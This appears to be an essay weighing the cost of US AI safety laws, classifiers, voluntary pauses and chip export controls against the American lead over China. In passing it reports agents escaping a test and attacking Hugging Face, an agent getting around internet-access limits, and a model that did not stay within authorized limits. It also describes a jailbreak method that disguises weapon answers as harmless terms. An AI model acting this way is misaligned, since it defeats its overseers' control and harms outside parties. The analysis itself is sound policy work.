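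The other error is to treat every lead as too small. After giving his figure of six to nine months, Sacks concluded that "every month counts", but he could have said the same about two months or two years. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none of them had a clear answer. Without one, a better measurement of the lead can't change anybody's mind about a safeguard.

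## What safeguards cost a leading developer

The claim that safeguards slow the leader is easier to judge if we compare the delay they cause with the length of the lead. American models lead by roughly six to eight months. The state safety laws passed so far probably use up a few days of that, counting only direct effects. Indirect effects, such as slower decisions and discouraged recruits, could be larger and are much harder to measure. Pauses can cause delays of weeks, and there were several in 2026.

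### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three states have passed safety laws for frontier developers, but as of early December 2026 only California's is in force. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must:

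- publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it protects its weights from theft;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarizing its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models inside the company, normally every three months;
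- report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

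SB 53 sets no safety standard that models have to meet, and developers don't need anyone's permission to release a model. They can publish the required report on the day of release, as part of the "system card" that large developers already put out. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 but removed it before the final version, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

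The duty to follow one's own framework could prove the most burdensome part. If a company's framework promises to withhold any model above a certain level of risk, SB 53 makes that promise legally binding, which could someday prevent a release. The duty also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to carry out the law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list how much detail to require among the choices California faces.

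New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, copies much of California's language. The main differences, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), are that New York allows 72 hours to report an incident, makes large developers disclose their owners, and lets a new state office write further rules. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

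Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of developers' safety practices. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit and framework requirements start a year later. Lawyers disagree about some other dates. National Law Review says whistleblower protections start in 2028, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says 2027.

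| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time if there is an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Report on each new model | By release | By release | By release, from 2028 |

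Developers were already doing much of the work these laws require. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. American companies that sell in Europe also face the European Union's AI Act, whose strictest rules for general-purpose models start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how to comply, covers more kinds of harm than the state laws do and calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions. CSIS found that the code's provisions map closely onto the state laws, so a developer that follows it has little left to do for California. A state law therefore adds only the cost of work a company would not otherwise have done, which is much less than its whole safety budget.

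OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports. A company that expected audits to make it lose the race with China would presumably have fought them. OpenAI may have had other motives, such as heading off something stricter, so its endorsement is only modest evidence that the burden is tolerable. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favors light regulation, also calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

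### Alexander's estimate

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has tried to estimate the cost of laws of this kind. He guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, have annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. A company would pay higher salaries, so he allows $25 million. Writing before GPT-6 came out, he expected its training to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion. Even at the low end, testing would add only a thousandth to the cost of training.

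He then asked people who work at AI labs whether this seemed right. They told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times as high, or 1 percent. Alexander adds perhaps another 1 percent for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he hears safety advocates will ask for next. If American developers could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, a 2 percent increase in cost would reduce that to 9.8 times.

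If the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, as assumed earlier, a developer whose costs rise by a fraction x falls behind by ln(1 + x) / ln 5 years. The last column of the table uses the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index.

| Increase in training cost | Setback | Points on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2.3 days | 0.1 |
| 2 percent | 4.5 days | 0.2 |
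| 10 percent | 22 days | 0.8 |

Even the 10 percent case falls within the one-point margin that Epoch treats as a tie.

Alexander's inputs are rough guesses, and the result depends heavily on the price of a training run. If a run cost $2.5 billion, his $25 million of testing would be 1 percent of it, and the tenfold adjustment would bring the total to 10 percent, or about three weeks. On the other hand, he counts all of the testing as a cost of the law, although the largest developers would do much of it anyway.

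The bigger weakness is that Alexander counts delay as a percentage of cost. A test that costs almost nothing still sets the developer back a month if training has to stop for a month while it runs. By the same formula, a week of delay does as much harm as a 3 percent rise in training costs, which is nearly $800 million on a $25 billion run. A developer that cared only about speed would spend a hundred times Alexander's testing budget to avoid a month's wait. It is therefore more useful to ask which work has to wait for a safeguard than how much the safeguard costs.

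Safeguards often delay a developer's work very little. Evaluators can test early versions of a model while training continues, and engineers can begin work on the next model while evaluators finish with the last one. Holding back a release delays revenue, but the company's own researchers can still use the model unless the safeguard also restricts internal use. SB 53 requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they review risks before using a model extensively inside the company. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement would consider a delay in internal use more serious than a delay in selling the model to the public.

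### Krishnan's reply

Rohit Krishnan (not Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser) makes the best-developed objection to Alexander's estimate in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He accepts most of Alexander's points but disagrees with the conclusion, mainly because he thinks direct spending is a poor guide to the burden of compliance.

Krishnan argues that Alexander's figure of 1 or 2 percent would be right if safety work could be kept strictly separate from a company's other work. In practice, other people have to answer the evaluators' questions, attend their meetings and wait for their decisions, so the whole organization tries new ideas more slowly. His example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees work in the legal department. They make up 2.5 percent of the staff, but he thinks they slow the business by far more than that. He adds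 that Facebook presumably considers the slowdown worthwhile, given the trouble its lawyers prevent.

He also expects rules to accumulate. Financial regulation after 2008 and aviation security after September 11 both began with sensible-sounding guardrails and kept growing, so a law that is easy to comply with today may lead to more burdensome ones. And he doubts that more compliance work would attract the brilliant 22-year-olds the labs want to hire.

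If Krishnan is right about friction, the delay is larger than Alexander's and grows every year. A tax of 1 percent on every training run keeps a developer about two days behind where it would have been. But if friction slows all research by 5 percent, the developer loses another 18 days every year. At that rate, a seven-month lead would last almost 12 years if nothing else changed. At 20 percent, it would last about three. The result therefore depends heavily on how much friction slows research, and neither writer has that figure. Krishnan gives the example of Facebook's legal department but doesn't measure how much the lawyers slow the company down.

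The record since Alexander wrote is mixed on whether rules accumulate. Illinois now requires the outside audits that California dropped, and the draft federal bill of June 2026 would have required them every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Existing laws will also cover more models without any new vote. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but Mondaq cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Other rules have become lighter. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but CSIS finds no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Alexander expected audits to come next and included them in his second percentage point, so the Illinois requirement doesn't change his total.

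The worry that safeguards drive away recruits has the least support. One reader replied to Krishnan that the strong researchers he knows generally want AGI built with some care, and that many of them have moved to Anthropic. That is an anecdote, but it fits what we can see of the companies. CSIS cites a tracker of how well developers have kept the safety commitments they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Anthropic got a B–, and the other leading labs got a C or worse. Anthropic also makes some of the most capable models in the world. It might have done even better without its safety work, but its success is hard to reconcile with the idea that such work drives talented people away.

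Krishnan argues more broadly that the answer depends on too many unknowns for Alexander to be so confident. He lists five, including how suddenly AI improves, how hard it is to make safe and how fast China can catch up. Giving each four possible values produces 1,024 possible worlds, and he thinks Alexander is right in only some of them. This is a fair warning, but we can't infer much about how likely a claim is to fail from the number of worlds in which it fails. Krishnan had Anthropic's Claude assign the probabilities and doesn't vouch for the result.

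He also concedes that most of the regulations proposed so far don't seem to do serious damage, and that whistleblower protections and testing before release can be useful. He thinks people should argue about particular rules instead of being for or against AI safety regulation in general. He and Alexander would probably agree more often than they disagree about the six kinds of safeguard in the first section.

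Developers already have most of the evidence that could settle the remaining questions. Their records would show how much time passed between the end of each model's training and its release, and whether that changed after January 2026. Time sheets or surveys could show how many hours researchers outside the safety teams spend on compliance, and recruiters know why candidates turn down offers. Comparing companies just above and just below the $500 million revenue line would also help, although there are very few. Comparing states won't work, because the leading developers sell the same models nationwide and have to meet the strictest state's rules.

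### Filters against misuse

Anthropic has published measurements of the drawbacks of one safeguard, its classifiers. These are separate programs that monitor conversations with a model and block those in which a user seeks help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in tests of the first version, advanced jailbreaks succeeded 86 percent of the time against an unprotected model and 4.4 percent against a protected one.

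The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers raised the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic had earlier reported that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the system's successor, reports that the added compute and refusals limited how widely anyone could use the first version.

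Attackers had learned to disguise dangerous answers, for instance by having the model call chemicals "food flavorings". A classifier that checks only the answer can miss this, so the engineers first built one that reads the question and answer together. It cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but increased compute by 50 percent. They then added an initial check that uses very little compute, reading signals the model has already computed while writing its reply. Only conversations flagged by this check go to the compute-intensive classifier.

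The final system adds about 1 percent to compute. According to the version of the paper in the ICLR conference proceedings, it uses one-fortieth of the compute of the classifier that read both sides of the conversation. In a month of real traffic, the system refused one in 2,000 harmless requests. Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness, but no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works across many dangerous questions.

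This compute comes from the share used to run models, not train them, so it affects the race only if the developer trains less as a result. Suppose, as a bad case, that a developer uses equal amounts of compute for training and for serving customers, and takes all the compute for the classifiers from training. The first version of the classifiers would then have delayed it by about two months, and the current version by about two days. The actual delay is probably shorter, because a developer could instead raise prices, buy more chips or screen only its most capable models.

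Anthropic measured its own product and has a commercial interest in the result. It may also be easier to reduce the compute needed for classifiers for weapons questions than for hacking filters, because legitimate and criminal hacking requests look much alike. Still, the drop in added compute from 23.7 percent to about 1 percent suggests that early figures for a safeguard's overhead can be badly misleading. It is also a reason to write rules about the result a developer must achieve, since a law requiring the first version of the classifiers by name would have locked in the higher overhead.

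The cost of safety training is harder to estimate because the work overlaps with making a model useful. Krishnan says that much of what people call AI safety is ordinary engineering, such as getting a model to do what the user asks and to stop making things up. A developer would fund that work even without a legal requirement or a Chinese competitor. Training a model to refuse requests is more likely to make it less useful, and one measure of that loss is how often it refuses requests it should answer.

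### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and fall of 2026, leading American developers stopped some of their own work for safety reasons, which gives us a rough natural experiment. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced on August 31 that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

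In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

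None of this visibly damaged the companies' position. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion in late September, up from about $40 billion reported in August, though such a large jump in six weeks calls for some caution. GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, scored 167 on Epoch's index, 17 points above GPT-5 from 13 months earlier. This is a gain of about 16 points a year, slightly above the recent trend. In late November, the American lead over China appeared to be growing.

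This evidence is limited because we can't tell how much faster OpenAI would have moved if it had kept training through August. Most of Astra's training probably came before the pauses, and so did the work behind the summer's revenue. The companies also chose what to stop and when, and presumably picked the work they could interrupt with the least harm. A pause that a regulator imposed at a bad moment could set a company back more.

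Epoch's index could not have shown a two-week pause in any case. At 14 points a year, a complete halt would have to last 26 days to put a developer one point behind, and OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its work. A two-week halt shortens a seven-month lead by at most about two weeks, or 7 percent, unless it has knock-on effects such as staff leaving or a missed window for using a data center. That is several times the delay from Alexander's audits and reports, but still a small part of the lead. The September pause and the shelved release could have caused longer delays, and their effects will take longer to appear.

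It is also debatable whether these delays should be blamed on safeguards. OpenAI's August pause followed a July incident in which its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. If better containment had prevented the attack, the company might have kept training. Alexander argues similarly that governments tend to overreact after a disaster, so a light rule now could prevent a much more burdensome one later. Some safeguards may therefore save a developer time overall.

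### Colorado and rules on everyday uses

Alexander's low estimate applies only to rules on the companies that train frontier models. He thinks rules on everyday uses could do real harm in the race with China, and his example is the Colorado AI Act of 2024. It covered organizations that used AI to help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, insure or admit. They would have had to assess their systems for discrimination every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal.

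These duties would have fallen on schools, hospitals and small businesses, many of which have no one to handle them, so some might have decided not to use AI. Alexander worries about this because he believes China is counting on deploying slightly worse models faster. A company that trains models can absorb the 1 percent cost, but there is no simple way to measure what an economy loses when thousands of cautious managers delay using a new tool.

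Colorado's 2024 AI act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis complained of its "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, and on May 14, 2026, he signed a replacement, weeks before the original was due to begin on June 30 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, which led the state to set up a bipartisan committee. The 2024 act is therefore a poor example of a burden on American companies, since none ever had to obey it, although some no doubt spent money preparing for it.

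The replacement, SB 26-189, drops the impact assessments. An organization that uses automated tools to influence an important decision must tell people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the organization must explain the tool's role within 30 days. The person can ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human review the decision. Spreadsheets, antivirus software and chatbots that only provide information are exempt. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court challenge from xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

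Krishnan cites Colorado's rules against Alexander as proof that AI rules already reach the businesses that use AI. Colorado's rules do, but the 2024 act targeted discrimination, and SB 53 puts no duties on a hospital that buys a chatbot. The example is better evidence for his advice to look at each rule separately. It also counts against his claim that rules only accumulate, since Colorado cut its law back before enforcing it, partly because of objections like his.

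Even the original act would have done little to slow the training of frontier models. Under the new act, if a bank uses a developer's product to screen loan applicants, the developer mainly has to give the bank technical documentation and tell it about important changes. That takes some work, but the developer can start its next training run without waiting for the bank to review the documentation.

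## Whether speed or security preserves the lead

If a safeguard delays American developers by a month, their lead shrinks by a full month only if Chinese developers keep the same pace. Chinese developers learn a good deal from American work, so the delay may slow them too. An American developer can also lose its lead without slowing down, if a rival copies its work.

### How advances spread

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI knowledge is "leaky". Some of it spreads through publication. In 2017, Google researchers published a paper describing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Knowledge also spreads when companies release models openly. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama models, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1.

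A competitor can also learn from seeing that a method works. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said little about how it had made it. Researchers had long suspected that giving a model more time to compute an answer would help, but they didn't know how well this would work at scale until they saw o1. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to runners breaking the four-minute mile once somebody had shown it was possible. It also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months.

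Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, but this probably helps American companies more than Chinese ones, because American labs pay better and most Chinese researchers who join American institutions stay. Theft is the hardest route to assess. Arbel and Tokson mention one known breach of a major AI company, but they don't claim that anyone has stolen the weights of a frontier model. Stolen weights would be worth more than anything else on this list, because the thief could run the model without training it.

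Knowledge also flows from China to the United States. The American lab Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train one of its models, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Epoch AI doubts that copying methods does much to close the gap, since both sides do it. Epoch thinks distillation is different because it gives more help to the developer with less compute.

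### What distillation is worth

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. The labs collected Claude's answers to train on, mostly in coding and software tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning behind them.

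Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, a direct example of a leader's progress helping a follower.

None of the three labs had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Outsiders can't easily check the accusation, because Anthropic holds the account records. Anthropic also competes with these labs and says the findings support the export controls it campaigns for. But OpenAI and Google have published their own reports, which Toner (2026) cited in Senate testimony, and the FBI made similar accusations in September. 80,000 Hours cites a later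 claim by Anthropic that Alibaba alone exchanged 151 million messages with Claude in three months. It seems safe to assume that large-scale distillation happened, though the exact numbers are less certain.

It is harder to say how much distillation helped. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calls the impact of the three campaigns "very mixed" in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Anthropic's figures partly support this. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. If Moonshot's and DeepSeek's exchanges were as long, they would have obtained about 26 billion and a little over 1 billion, respectively. Researchers have needed about 4 billion to distill R1 into another model. So MiniMax and Moonshot would have had plenty of data, but DeepSeek's known exchanges probably explain little of its success,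 unless Anthropic missed many more of its accounts.

Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation lets a developer match a given model with several times less compute, but not ten times less. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap, as if China had four times as many chips. (The gap is 16-fold, so closing it fully would take two fourfold gains.) 80,000 Hours uses distillation to explain why Chinese models are about six months behind, when compute alone would put them 13 months behind. But published research, hiring and China's own inventions presumably explain some of that difference too.

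Other writers think distillation matters even less. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, says it gives a model a useful start in reasoning but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Chan told a House committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese labs have published real innovations that American researchers recognize.

If Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, American delays also delay China to some extent. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment compares the two countries to a speedboat pulling a water skier, and The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) uses the analogy to argue that slowing the United States would slow China too. The analogy is too strong for a short pause, because Chinese labs do their own research and can keep learning from American models already on sale.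 If they are six months behind, they still have six months of American work to absorb, so a long slowdown would hold them back more than a two-week one.

### Whether there is a finish line

Arbel and Tokson also object to the word "race." The space race ended when somebody reached the Moon, but they see no equivalent endpoint in AI. Weapons and methods spread, so any lead is temporary and the competition continues. They argue that a country could win permanently only by using its lead to disable its rival, whether by conquering it, destroying its research or threatening it with annihilation, and that anyone who wants this should say so openly.

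Arbel and Tokson acknowledge two strong counterexamples, stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the process used to print the finest circuits on chips. In both, the leaders have stayed ahead for decades. They reply that these leads depend on factories, huge investments and know-how that people gain only by doing the work, while AI advances spread through papers, online services and people changing jobs.

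That describes AI models well, but not the chips they run on. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, and China can't buy them. Even the previous generation took a long time to master. ASML sold the first such machine in 2003, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, first used the design for 7-nanometer chips in 2018. The American advantage in models therefore leaks quickly, but the advantage in chips that supports it hardly leaks at all. Epoch AI still considers compute the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, although Arbel and Tokson claim that o1 shifted the contest away from compute and toward clever methods, where Chinese labs could innovate. Training a reasoning model also needs compute, because it takes a lot of trial and error.

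The best reply to Arbel and Tokson is that recursive self-improvement could turn a short lead into a large advantage. Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles every six months. A seven-month lead then makes the leader 2.2 times as capable as the follower. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same lead makes it 128 times as capable. Arbel and Tokson say that followers would soon catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. In this example, the follower would reach the leader's current level in seven months, but the leader would have advanced further by then. It could also do a great deal with its advantage in the meantime.

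They also doubt that improvement would speed up this much. Technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and AI research would still have to wait for chips and electricity. These doubts are reasonable, but nobody knows how much these limits will matter. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the research help that companies get from their own models as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. It expected that to change within a few years, and the change could widen the gap even if China's share of compute stayed the same.

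Rapid self-improvement would not make a lead permanent by itself. The leader would have to use its months of advantage to stop the follower, and until then it would have to keep its models from being stolen. If a spy copied the weights of an automated researcher, the leader would immediately lose its seven-month lead, except for any advantage in chips. So someone who expects recursive self-improvement has a strong reason to care about speed and at least as strong a reason to care about security.

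### Safeguards that protect the lead

Several safeguards make models harder to copy. The security measures that keep spies from stealing weights from a data center also make it harder for a misbehaving model to copy itself out. Astral Codex Ten calls SB 53 the strictest existing AI cybersecurity regulation, though the law lets developers set their own level of security.

Anthropic looks for distillation with classifiers that detect repetitive requests from coordinated accounts, and it has tightened checks on the educational and research accounts that fraudsters used most. Knowing who its customers are and watching for suspicious patterns also helps a company catch someone planning a cyberattack. But Toner notes that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use, so these checks can drive customers away.

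Safety advocates also want chips to report their location, which would help inspectors verify a future international pause and make smuggling much easier to detect. A developer that withholds a model, or offers it only to vetted customers, gives rivals less to distill. Some of what people count as a drawback of limiting a release therefore helps preserve the American lead.

Other safeguards could weaken the lead. The history of o1 suggests that a rival can benefit from learning just that something works, so a detailed public report on a new model's abilities might help Chinese labs decide what to pursue. But companies reveal most of this when they advertise the model, and SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. Reports about models used only internally are riskier, because rivals might not otherwise know that those models exist. An agency that collects such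 reports and an outside auditor with access to the weights also become targets for spies. These risks justify limiting who sees what and securing the agency's computers, but not doing without reports and audits.

### Chips

Export controls probably affect the lead more than any other policy. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated how much AI compute each country would gain in 2026 under different rules, counting all chips in units of Nvidia's B300. It projected that American companies would produce chips equal to 6.89 million B300s, with three-quarters staying in the United States, and that Chinese companies would produce the equivalent of 167,000. If no American chips reached China, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China. If smugglers diverted 4 percent of American production, about the rate in 2024, China would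 get the equivalent of another 276,000 B300s. Because that is more than China would produce itself, the ratio would fall below 12.

The other scenarios involve selling China the B30A, a chip Nvidia was reportedly planning for that market, with half the performance of a B300 at about half the price. The last column converts each ratio into months, assuming, as before, that training compute grows fivefold a year.

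| Policy in 2026 | US gain in compute relative to China's | Equivalent lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| No sales, no smuggling | 31 times | 26 |
| No sales, smuggling continues | 11.2 to 11.7 times | 18 |
| China buys 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 3.3 to 4.0 times | 9 to 10 |
| China buys 45 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 1.7 to 2.4 times | 4 to 6.5 |
| All American chip companies sell to China | between 1.6 times and slightly less than China | 3.5 to slightly behind |

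The lower figures assume that every chip sold to China means one fewer for other customers, while the higher ones assume that manufacturers can make extra chips. The months are only a rough guide, because the ratios describe one year's new chips, not each country's total, and not all of a country's compute goes into training. The Institute for Progress also favors strict controls. But even substantial errors would not change the comparison with safety rules, because going from continued smuggling to heavy Nvidia sales would shorten the lead by about a year on this measure, while a 2 percent increase in training costs would shorten it by less than five days.

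The government did not allow sales on this scale. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) recounts that the administration decided in November 2025 against exporting a Blackwell chip, Nvidia's newest generation, weeks before it approved sales of the older H200. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, January 2026), the government reviews such sales case by case instead of presuming it will deny them. One condition is that shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the amount shipped to American customers. Beijing still told its AI companies to hold off on buying, to protect Chinese chipmakers.

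Chinese companies found other ways to get compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits and rented chips abroad. According to 80,000 Hours, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers and bring it home.

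Enforcing chip export controls can work. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to export them, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

### The rule on overseas data centers

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not legally buy. The Institute for Progress estimated that rented chips could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

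On November 16, the Commerce Department released a rule to limit this, and it took effect on November 19. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts it at about 750 H100s, which are older and slower. Suppliers also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report on their chips there.

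The rule requires licenses rather than imposing a ban. Officials will review applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and data centers already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to get a license. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so the terms could still change. The rule also repealed a Biden-era export control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. The government had never enforced that control, and a licensing requirement wouldn't have stopped a thief, but the repeal reduces legal protection for weights while legal protection for chips increases.

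It is too early to know how well the rule works. If officials enforce it, it could preserve far more of the lead than loosening any existing state safety law would.

### The case against export controls

One objection to the controls is that they will help China build its own chip industry. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, which can put the money into better chips. The Institute for Progress answers that Huawei can't meet even the demand it already has. The institute expected Huawei's 2026 output to equal 1 to 2 percent of American production, and blamed controls on chip-making equipment for the shortfall. Astral Codex Ten adds that Beijing wants its own chips badly enough to develop them whether or not it can buy American ones. Beijing's reluctance to let its companies buy H200s suggests this is right.

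The objection is stronger over a longer period. Controls could give the United States a bigger lead in 2027 but make China a stronger competitor in 2035. That trade is worth making if the next few years will be decisive, but it might not be if ordinary competition continues for decades.

Chinese labs have also adapted to having fewer chips. Alvin Wang Graylin calls the shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis" in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), although the labs still want more high-end chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) warns that even successful limits on training compute may not stop China from gaining an advantage in industry, where its factories generate useful data and open models need less compute to run. This is a good reason not to expect too much from export controls, but it doesn't show that selling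 more chips would help.

The controls may also make cooperation harder. China's Foreign Ministry said the November rule violated understandings between the two governments, and it threatened countermeasures. Chinese officials may see little point in matching American safeguards while Washington is trying to hold their industry back. The controls also give Washington something to trade, but only if it is willing to relax them for a good enough offer.

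### Opposing safety rules while selling chips

Astral Codex Ten and 80,000 Hours both accuse prominent people who cite the race with China of inconsistency for opposing safety rules that might shorten the US lead by days while supporting chip sales that could shorten it by months. Their main example is David Sacks, who said that every month counts and also pushed to loosen restrictions on chip sales abroad.

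Sacks could defend selling chips to China as progress if winning means, as he says, a world that runs on American technology. But he can't also rely on the idea that a few months' lead in frontier models will decide everything, because selling China the means to catch up would then be reckless. The charge of inconsistency is fair against people who switch between these two definitions of winning, and Sacks appears to do so.

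Other defenses of chip sales also conflict with the case against safety rules. Some people say that a shortage of chips makes Chinese labs more efficient. Astral Codex Ten replies that strict safety rules should then make American labs more efficient too, which the same people never claim. Others want to keep the American lead modest so that China doesn't panic and redouble its efforts, but then they can't object that a safety rule would slightly shrink the lead.

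The charge against the administration as a whole is weaker than it was at the start of 2026, because the November rule closed a channel that Chinese labs relied on.

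## When a lead is worth a greater risk of disaster

A safeguard that shortens the American lead could still be worth having if the disaster it guards against is likely enough or bad enough. People who make the race argument seldom compare the risk of losing the lead with the risk of that disaster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth came close when he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", a remark that Arbel and Tokson quote. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend.) He made the right comparison but did not estimate either risk.

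### A model of teams cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this choice. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and picks a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

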